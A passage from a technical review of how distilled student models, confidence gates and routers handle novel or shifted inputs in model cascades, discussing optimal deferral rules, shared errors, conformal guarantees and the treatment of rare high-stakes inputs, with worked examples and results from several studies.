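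For the models trained in week 11, the teacher's energy AUROC fell from 0.869 after three and a half weeks to 0.784 after 35 weeks, while the student's fell from 0.854 to 0.793 and ended higher. The student also overtook the teacher when training started in week 37, but not when it started in week 24. The teacher stayed ahead by MSP throughout. Label smoothing was an exception among the students, because its gap to the teacher grew from 0.013 to 0.027 after the week-11 start.

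Averaging five networks doesn't explain the teacher's faster decline, measured by energy, because the individual networks declined on average as fast as the ensemble. The researcher's suggestion that a larger model learns more temporary patterns in the traffic is plausible but untested.

Classification declined much more than detection. The student's macro-F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.69 over the 35 weeks after the start in week 11. By then, the student would misclassify many connections to familiar services, so a cascade would have to defer those to the teachers as well. The teachers also lost about 20 points, so deferring to them would help less than at the start.

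### Shortcuts and inherited overconfidence

A small model might also handle misleading features worse. To test this, the researcher added an artificial feature with eight possible values to the training data. When the feature was reliable, it narrowed the 102 services to about 13. At test time, it pointed either to the right service or to a wrong one, and the difference in macro-F1 between the two cases measured how much a model relied on it.

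When the shortcut feature was reliable 90% of the time in training, the difference was 0.103 for a teacher network with 2.3 million parameters, 0.185 for a directly trained student and 0.196 for a distilled one. Both students relied on the shortcut nearly twice as much as the teacher, so the cause seems to be their size rather than distillation. When the feature was always reliable in training, all three models depended on it heavily. Relying on one clue can hurt novelty detection because the model may overlook other signs that an input is unfamiliar, but the experiment didn't measure this directly.

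Overconfidence passed from teacher to student even when the student was never exposed to the shortcut. A student's ECE was 0.9 percentage points higher when its teacher had learned the shortcut than when it had an ordinary teacher. The shortcut had raised the teacher's confidence, which passed to the student through the teacher's probabilities. But the overconfident student's energy AUROC was 0.020 higher, so its worse calibration did not harm detection.

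### Smaller students and other kinds of distillation

The researcher also varied the student's width from the standard 48. Reducing it to 16 lowered the directly trained student's energy AUROC by 0.024, while doubling it to 96 made no clear difference. At $T=4$, the distilled student was worse than the directly trained one at every width, though its deficit shrank from 0.030 for the narrowest student to 0.026 for the standard one and 0.017 for the widest. A student can therefore be too small, and distillation did not compensate for that. These comparisons used only energy and MSP, so they don't show how large a student has to be for its features to match the teacher's.

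Distilling the ensemble's distribution of predictions gave the worst energy AUROC, 0.742. However, this student's Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.077 higher than that of the student distilled at $T=1$. The training method explains much of this contrast. The student was trained to match the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, whose logarithm is the energy score, with the target capped at 10,000. This cap can distort the energy score but leave the features useful. The five networks in the ensemble also disagreed relatively little, so the student had less to learn.

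Because the teacher's advantage lay in its features, the researcher trained a student to reproduce how similar those features were for each pair of inputs in a batch. This student's Mahalanobis AUROC was only 0.014 higher than the directly trained student's, a difference that could be due to chance. Distilling the same teacher's logits at $T=4$ gave a gain of 0.078.

The explanation offered is that pairwise similarities don't change when the feature space rotates or changes scale, while the Mahalanobis score does. But that is not true of the Mahalanobis score. Rotating all the features by a matrix $R$ turns $\Sigma$ into $R\Sigma R^\top$, and the two changes cancel:

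$$(Rf - R\mu)^\top (R\Sigma R^\top)^{-1} (Rf - R\mu) = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

A uniform change of scale cancels in the same way. A more likely explanation is that the student matched the similarities poorly. The researcher never tuned the weight of this part of the loss, so the result is weak evidence against distilling features.

### How far the findings extend

The Mahalanobis comparison between teacher and student needs caution because the score can depend on both the number of feature dimensions and the length of the feature vectors. The teachers' features have 600 or 1,200 dimensions, and the students' have 128. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that a Swin transformer had a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, against 31.3% for a comparable but less accurate vision transformer. The Swin model's feature vectors varied greatly in length, and images with short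 vectors tended to look in-distribution whether or not they were. Scaling every vector to the same length improved detection in most of the 44 models tested.

The gains from $T=4$ and label smoothing are more reliable than the size of the teacher's lead because they come from comparing students that share an architecture. All the feature-based results are exploratory because the researcher added them after seeing the main results. Fifteen of the 18 windows share at least one week of traffic with a window from another start date, so the windows are not independent tests and the reported intervals are too narrow.

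The "novel" services existed all year, but the researcher withheld them from training. A service that launches after training might use a new protocol or produce traffic unlike anything in the training data, which could make it easier or harder to detect.

Even with these limits, the experiment shows that a small student can do at least as well as its teacher by some scores, and that distillation need not make it worse than direct training. But the experiment doesn't support the assumption that a student with a good teacher will detect novelty well. At the temperature that gave the highest accuracy, the student gained nothing from the teacher, and at the higher temperature, label smoothing did better than distillation without extra computation.

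The experiment provides little evidence about students of large pretrained models. A student of BERT or DINOv3 could lose distinctions that its teacher learned from far broader data and that its own training set might not contain. The experiment could not test for this loss, because none of its networks had large-scale pretraining and both teachers learned from the same kind of labelled traffic as the students.

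## Cascades when the inputs shift

In a cascade, detecting a novel input improves the answer only if the small model defers the input to the large model and the large model answers it correctly.

### The optimal rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible deferral rule for two fixed models. Let $\eta_1(x)$ be the probability that the small model's answer to $x$ is right, and $\eta_2(x)$ the same probability for the large model. Let $c$ be the cost of calling the large model, measured in errors, so that at $c = 0.1$ ten calls cost as much as one wrong answer. Keeping the input has an expected cost of $1 - \eta_1(x)$, and deferring it has an expected cost of $1 - \eta_2(x) + c$. Deferring is cheaper when

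$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

Suppose $c = 0.1$. If the online shop's small model has a 5% chance of handling the message about the smoking charger correctly and the large model has an 80% chance, the small model should defer. If a message is so garbled that the chances are 10% and 12%, the small model should keep it, even though its answer has a 90% chance of being wrong. A wrong decision adds the distance between $\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x)$ and $c$ to the expected loss, so mistakes in close cases matter little.

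The cat-and-dog classifier can't label an airplane correctly, so $\eta_1 = 0$. If the large model has the same two labels, $\eta_2 = 0$ as well, and the optimal rule never defers the airplane, however easy it is to detect. Deferring an input from an unknown class helps only if the second model can do something the first can't, such as choose from more classes, answer in free text or decline to answer.

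### When the small model's confidence is enough

Nobody knows $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ in practice, so most cascades put a threshold on the small model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that if ranking inputs by $\eta_1$ gives the same order as ranking them by $\eta_1 - \eta_2$, a threshold on $\eta_1$ is as accurate as the optimal rule at every deferral rate. The simplest case is a large model that is equally likely to be right on every input, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order.

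The lemma is about the true probability $\eta_1$, which the MSP only estimates. A confidence gate can therefore fail because the MSP is a bad estimate, or because $\eta_1$ is the wrong quantity to rank by. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which the gate fails and tested each with image classifiers.

One cascade paired a small network trained on all of ImageNet with a larger second model that specialized in dogs, trained on dog images and only a small fraction of the others. The confidence gate sent the specialist many images that weren't dogs, and it did worse on those than the small network.

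Noisy labels cause a different kind of waste. When the researchers randomized the training labels of 10 or 25 CIFAR-100 classes, neither model could do better than chance on those classes. The small model had low confidence on them, so it used up calls by deferring to the large model, which did no better.

The third situation is distribution shift. Both models were trained on 500 images of each common class and 50 of each rare one, then tested on equal numbers of every class. The larger network did better on the rare classes, but the small network's confidence poorly predicted which images the larger one would do better on.

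A learned rule did better in all three situations. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a tiny network on the small model's output probabilities to predict 1 when only the large model is right, −1 when only the small one is, and 0 otherwise. The rule brought little or no gain under ordinary conditions, and it overfitted badly in one specialist setting. The shift they tested changed only how common each class was, and they left inputs from unknown classes to future work. The learned rule is weak on such inputs because its only input is the small model's probabilities. In the earlier two-feature example, it would treat the familiar input (3, 0) and the novel input (3, 5) identically.

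### Five hundred novel inputs

Suppose a cascade receives 500 novel inputs. The weak model is right on 20% of the inputs it handles, and the strong model is right on 70%. If the gate sends 60% of the inputs to the strong model, the strong model gets 90 of 300 wrong and the weak model gets 160 of 200 wrong, for a total of 250 errors. If the gate sends 90%, the strong model gets 135 of 450 wrong and the weak model gets 40 of 50 wrong, for a total of 175.

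In general, with $N$ novel inputs, a share $d$ caught, and accuracies $a$ for the cheap model and $b$ for the strong one,

$$\text{errors} = N\bigl[(1-a) - d\,(b-a)\bigr]$$

Better detection raises $d$, but its effect is multiplied by the gap between the two models:

| Share of novel inputs caught | Errors if the strong model is right on 70% | Errors if it is right on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 400 |
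| 60% | 250 | 370 |
| 90% | 175 | 355 |
| 100% | 150 | 350 |

Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% sends 150 more inputs to the strong model. These calls prevent 75 errors if the strong model is right on 70% of novel inputs, but only 15 if it is right on 30%. At $c = 0.1$, 150 calls count the same as 15 errors, so the better detector gives no net benefit in the second case. Better detection helps only when the strong model's accuracy on novel inputs exceeds the weak model's by more than $c$.

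The example leaves out false alarms on familiar inputs and holds both accuracies fixed as the gate catches more novel inputs. In practice, the novel inputs that are hardest for a gate to catch tend to look most like familiar ones, and the small model may be right about more of them.

### Gatekeeper on clean and corrupted images

The small model's confidence would be a better gate if it dropped whenever the small model was wrong. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, train for this directly with a loss called Gatekeeper. Starting from a small model that has already learned its task, they fine-tune it with

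$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{incorr}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on training examples that the small model currently gets right. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{incorr}}$ is computed on the examples it gets wrong, and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its prediction and the uniform distribution over classes. This is close to outlier exposure, but uses the model's own mistakes in place of the outliers.

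Rabanser and colleagues measure deferral performance as the share of the gap between random and perfect deferral that a cascade closes, averaged over all deferral rates. Lower values of $\alpha$ raised this score for image classifiers, for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model deferring to a 7-billion one, and for models that describe pictures. Lower values also made the small model less accurate, since it partly stopped learning hard examples. Prompts that told Gemma to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, did not reliably help. On two of the image datasets the small model was distilled from the large one, so the method isn't limited to directly trained models. But the mistakes used in training and the test data all came from familiar distributions.

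Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested Gatekeeper on damaged images. They paired a small convolutional network with a ResNet-18, chose $\alpha = 0.9$ on clean images, and kept the confidence threshold at 0.7. Some test images had noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions at five levels of severity. Others came in 30-frame sequences that got gradually worse.

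| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone before tuning, clean | 75.2% | 35.7% |
| Large model alone, clean | 94.1% | 77.1% |
| Cascade, clean | 92.2% | 74.4% |
| Cascade, noise, mildest to most severe | about 58% to 38% | about 46% to 10% |
| Cascade, weather, mildest to most severe | about 90% to 75% | about 68% to 42% |
| Cascade, gradual sequences | 80% to 85% | 51% to 59% |
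| Share deferred, clean | 50.5% | 78.7% |
| Share deferred, gradual sequences | 34% to 39% | 59% to 62% |

The cascade failed on noisy images from both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the large model was still useful under the mildest noise, with 84% accuracy against 67% for the small one. But deferral performance fell from 0.686 on clean images to 0.35 under noise, and the cascade lost about 19 percentage points that better deferral could have recovered. On CIFAR-100, severe noise pushed both models below 10% accuracy, leaving nothing for better deferral to recover. The second column of the worked example shows a milder form of this.

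The gradual sequences are the most worrying for anyone running a cascade, because the small model deferred less as the images got worse. Its predictions also became steadier. In the weather sequences, the cascade changed its answer between frames 67% less often on CIFAR-10 and 76% less often on CIFAR-100. An operator who monitored only stability and compute use would have seen both improve while accuracy fell.

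Mitra and colleagues suggest that the number of classes determines which failure occurs, but two datasets are too few to establish that. Their results also mostly describe ordinary confidence gates, since at $\alpha = 0.9$ the tuning raised deferral performance on clean CIFAR-10 images only from 0.674 to 0.686. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ raised it to 0.861, but the cascade's accuracy fell to 58.4%.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. A cascade at 58% under mild noise would be less accurate than either of its two models, which shouldn't happen if it defers better than at random. The reported tenfold cut in carbon emissions on CIFAR-100 (0.029 against 0.295 for the large model alone) is also implausible. A cascade that defers 79% of its inputs should use at least 79% of the large model's energy, yet this one's reported emissions are lower than those of the small model alone (0.042). The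 reported cut of about 40% on CIFAR-10 is more believable.

### Does the large model only make errors that the small one makes?

Rabanser and colleagues assume that every mistake of the large model is also a mistake of the small one. If so, deferring to the large model can never replace a right answer with a wrong one, and at worst wastes a call.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues had already found evidence against this in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021). They compared five sizes of BERT, from Mini with four layers to Large with 24. Comparing one model of each size isn't enough, because retraining changes individual answers. Two copies of BERT Base that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of examples, although their accuracies differed by 0.1 points. So Zhong and colleagues pretrained each size ten times, fine-tuned every copy five times,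 and measured how often each size got each example right.

To estimate how many apparent reversals were luck, they mixed the large and small models into two equal groups, which should differ only by chance, and subtracted the reversals found between those groups. On MNLI, BERT Large was less accurate than BERT Mini on at least 4% of examples, though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Across three tasks, this lower bound ranged from 1% to 4%. Wrong labels explain some of the reversals but not all. Among the MNLI examples with the clearest reversals, 66% had correct labels, compared with 86% in a control group.

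Random variation between training runs also matters for a cascade, because an operator runs one particular copy of each model. In one comparison from the same study, only BERT Base was right on 4.5% of examples, and only BERT Large was right on 7%. At those rates, deferring 1,000 randomly chosen inputs from Base to Large would correct about 70 answers and replace about 45 correct answers with wrong ones.

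Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives a newer example. When a 360-million-parameter model deferred to Phi-3.5-mini, a model ten times larger, accuracy rose on four of five benchmarks but fell from 70% to 50% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Each sample had at most 50 questions, and the same small model scored 40% on WinoGrande in another run, so this result is only weak evidence.

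In *System Switch* (2026), a fast decision model deferred to a slower reasoning model. A version of the fast model trained for the task was more accurate than the reasoning model. For that trained version, deferring the least confident decisions worked better than deferring at random, but never better than deferring none.

The assumption also affects how good a cascade could be. Take a small model that is right 70% of the time and a large one that is right 80% of the time:

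| Share of inputs | Large model's errors all shared | Errors mostly different |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70% | 55% |
| Only the large model right | 10% | 25% |
| Only the small model right | 0% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 20% | 5% |
| Best possible cascade | 80% | 95% |

When the two models make different errors, a perfect gate could reach 95% accuracy, well above either model alone. But a poor gate can also lose more accuracy, because switching to the large model would replace a correct answer with a wrong one on 15% of inputs.

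### Errors that student and teacher share

No gate can help with an input that both models get wrong. If a teacher confidently labels the message about the smoking charger a return and its student has learned to do the same, deferring adds a call to the teacher, but the customer still gets a postage label.

Language models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are both accurate overall, come from the same developer, or share a base architecture. Models in a cascade built from one family share at least the developer and the base architecture. But this measure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it doesn't test whether the larger model's errors are a subset of the smaller one's.

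*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation could arise without a shared flaw, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from different questions, so the comparison is inexact.

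Neither study included a student and its own teacher. Distillation could make their errors overlap more, since the loss rewards copying the teacher's mistakes as much as its right answers. But Stanton and colleagues found that the copying is far from complete, even when student and teacher have the same architecture.

Iterated amplification has a version of the same problem. Falling back on the expert and more copies of X can correct errors that come from answering a hard question in one step, but it is much less likely to correct a false claim that every copy repeats when answering subquestions.

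### Predicting whether the larger model will be right

The optimal rule depends on $\eta_2$, but running the large model to estimate it would defeat the purpose of a cascade. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, instead train a proxy with 86 million parameters to predict, from the question alone, how likely the large model is to answer correctly. Their small model is Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and their large model is Llama 2 with 70 billion. A simple classifier combines the proxy's prediction with signals from the small model's internal layers to estimate the chance that the small model is wrong *and* the large one is right.

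They score each method by its accuracy averaged over all deferral rates. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage:

| Basis for deferring | BoolQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.764 | 0.529 |
| Small model's top probability | 0.776 | 0.541 |
| Small model's internal layers | 0.789 | 0.544 |
| Internal layers and proxy | 0.784 | 0.554 |
| Internal layers and the large model's real confidence | 0.783 | 0.559 |

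The proxy clearly helps on MMLU, which covers many subjects of varying difficulty. The full system needs to defer only 12.5% of inputs to match the accuracy that the top probability reaches by deferring 20%, which cuts the total cost by 19.5%. The largest saving, 42.5%, is on BoolQ, where deferrals fall from 40% to 15%. But that saving isn't due to the proxy, because the internal layers do better without it on BoolQ.

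The proxy was trained on questions like those in the test, and Warren and Dras didn't try it on unfamiliar ones. On those, this small model would have to predict how a model about 800 times its size would handle a kind of question that neither the proxy nor the final classifier was trained on.

### Guarantees that shift removes

Some cascades come with a statistical guarantee. Shen certifies a confidence threshold from 200 labelled questions. If the model answers $n$ of them with confidence above the threshold and gets $k$ wrong, then with probability $1-\delta$ its true error rate above the threshold is at most

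$$\text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\; k+1,\; n-k)$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a quantile of the beta distribution. With no errors it simplifies to $1 - \delta^{1/n}$, so at $\delta = 5\%$, 29 correct answers in a row are enough to bound the error rate below 10%. Anyone who tries 20 thresholds and picks the best has to divide $\delta$ by 20, which raises the required number to 57.

Of 22 combinations of small model and test, only three received a certificate for an error rate of at most 20%, all with Qwen2.5 models of 7 or 14 billion parameters. None received one for 10%, not even Qwen2.5-14B on ARC-Challenge, where it answers 91.8% of questions correctly.

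The certificate assumes that future questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the 200. Shen states that the certificate is void under shift, and tested this by choosing thresholds on ARC-Challenge for a 20% error budget and applying them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters still answered 95.9% of the questions and got about half of them wrong. Recalibrating on TruthfulQA cut the excess for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters from 12.6 points to 0.9, but left Llama's at about 30, because Llama's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

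Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, give a related guarantee for whole cascades. The small model answers each question 16 times. The system keeps every answer that comes up often enough, using a cut-off chosen on labelled questions so that the right answer is kept at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. If exactly one answer is kept, the cascade accepts it, and otherwise it defers. With $K$ models, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most $K\alpha$.

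This guarantee requires new questions to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that a new question could just as well have been one of them. A message about a smoking charger isn't exchangeable with a month of billing queries. If the small model answers "return" to it 16 times out of 16, only that answer remains and the cascade accepts it. Mudgal saw this kind of failure in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, whose answers were consistent but wrong, so a gate based on disagreement between samples never triggered.

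A threshold chosen to limit errors on one dataset can be too loose or too strict on another. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a method that keeps adjusting its threshold as examples arrive. After the dataset changed, the error rate among the answers it gave exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), thresholds from MMLU were too strict for ARC. One model answered 28.8% of the questions instead of 69.5%, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered none. An operator can't tell which will happen without labelled examples of the new inputs.

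### Language-model routers on unfamiliar tasks

A router picks a model before any model has answered, usually by comparing the request with past requests. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested routers on kinds of task they had not trained on. They used two collections of benchmarks, RouterBench and SPROUT, held out one benchmark at a time, and scored each router by the quality of the answers minus a penalty for cost. The table gives averages over 13 sizes of penalty:

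| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| 100 nearest past requests, by meaning | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| 100 nearest past requests, by a language model's internal state | 0.701 | 0.773 |

On an unfamiliar task, looking up requests with a similar meaning was no better than ignoring the request. Torti and colleagues attributed this to misleading neighbors. On average, 78% of a RouterBench request's nearest neighbors came from one other benchmark with a similar topic or format, and that benchmark was rarely the best one for predicting which model would do well. Searching with the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B found more useful neighbors, often ones that required the same form of answer. Like the gate on a larger model's features, this method adds a compute-heavy forward pass, here through most of a 7-billion-parameter model.

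The router that is most accurate on familiar subjects may not be the most accurate on unfamiliar ones. *LLM Router* (2026) compared six routers on humanities and social science questions. When the training data covered all subjects, GraphRouter was the most accurate, at 91.3%. When the routers were trained only on science and engineering questions, GraphRouter's accuracy fell by 5.7 points and it dropped to fourth, while SharedTrunkNet lost only 0.7 points and became the most accurate. *SeLMRoute* (2026) also found lower accuracy on held-out datasets with every request representation it tested.

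When the small model in a cascade answers first, the cascade's success depends on how well that model's confidence predicts its errors. In the *System Switch* experiments, two of the most accurate models without task training had confidence scores that were no better than chance for choosing which inputs to defer. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) also found that the usefulness of confidence differed between models, in this case when grading students' work. Claude Haiku's confidence was informative enough for a cascade to match the larger model's accuracy at close to the small model's cost. Gemini Lite had the most to gain from deferral, but its confidence hardly varied, so its cascade never matched the larger model's accuracy.

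Mudgal's experiments show the other half of the optimal rule. The 360-million-parameter model gained an average of 26 points by deferring to Phi-3.5-mini, but only 3 by deferring to a larger model from its own family. The samples are too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but the difference is in the direction the rule predicts.

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025) examined more than 1,500 combinations of model, dataset and uncertainty measure, and found that the spread of a small model's uncertainty scores depended more on the model and the measure than on the data. The paper presents this as an advantage because an operator can set a threshold for a new task without examples from it. However, it also makes shift harder to detect. If the scores look much the same on an unfamiliar task, the gate will defer about the same share of inputs as before, even if the small model is now wrong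 far more often.

Training a model for a specific decision can help it make that decision in new situations. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) concerns software agents that must decide whether to carry out an action, ask a person or refuse. A model trained for this decision on eight services chose correctly 85% of the time on a service absent from that training. On the same service, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 81% and GPT-5.5 reached 76%. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters always asked, which was correct 31% of the time.

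### Rare inputs with high stakes

A gate can have a high overall AUROC and still rank the most important inputs badly. Suppose 1% of novel messages report a danger, and the gate's AUROC is 0.10 on those and 0.96 on the other 99%. The overall AUROC is 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.95. Ranking the danger reports perfectly would raise it by less than 0.01, which is smaller than many of the differences between published detectors.

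AUROC can be misleading even for common inputs. In *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026), AUROC and FPR95 gave sharply different assessments of detectors of new types of medical scan.

Guarantees for cascades average in the same way. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of *all* queries that receive a wrong accepted answer. If one stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to this share. With this definition, the risks from each stage can be added up, but rare failures look small. If one message in 1,000 is dangerous and the cascade gets every one wrong, those errors add only 0.1 percentage points, while the limit in the paper's main comparison is 45%. Dou and colleagues warn that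 their own guarantee does not protect subgroups, and recommend calibrating separately for them in high-stakes uses.

The optimal rule can take the stakes into account. If an error on input $x$ does $s(x)$ times the harm of an ordinary one, deferring is worthwhile when

$$s(x)\,\bigl[\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x)\bigr] > c$$

If mishandling a fire risk is 1,000 times as bad as sending a wrong postage label, then at $c = 0.1$ deferring is worthwhile even if the large model is only 0.01 percentage points more likely to be right. The shop should therefore defer such a message even if the small model is probably right. But a confidence score gives no information about $s(x)$. The shop could run a separate check for words such as "smoke" and "burning", though that covers only the dangers someone thought of in advance.

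Such a gate is also hard to test because rare inputs give small samples. If the shop collects 30 real messages about dangerous products and the gate defers all 30, its miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% by the Clopper–Pearson bound, and that bound applies only to dangers like those in the sample.
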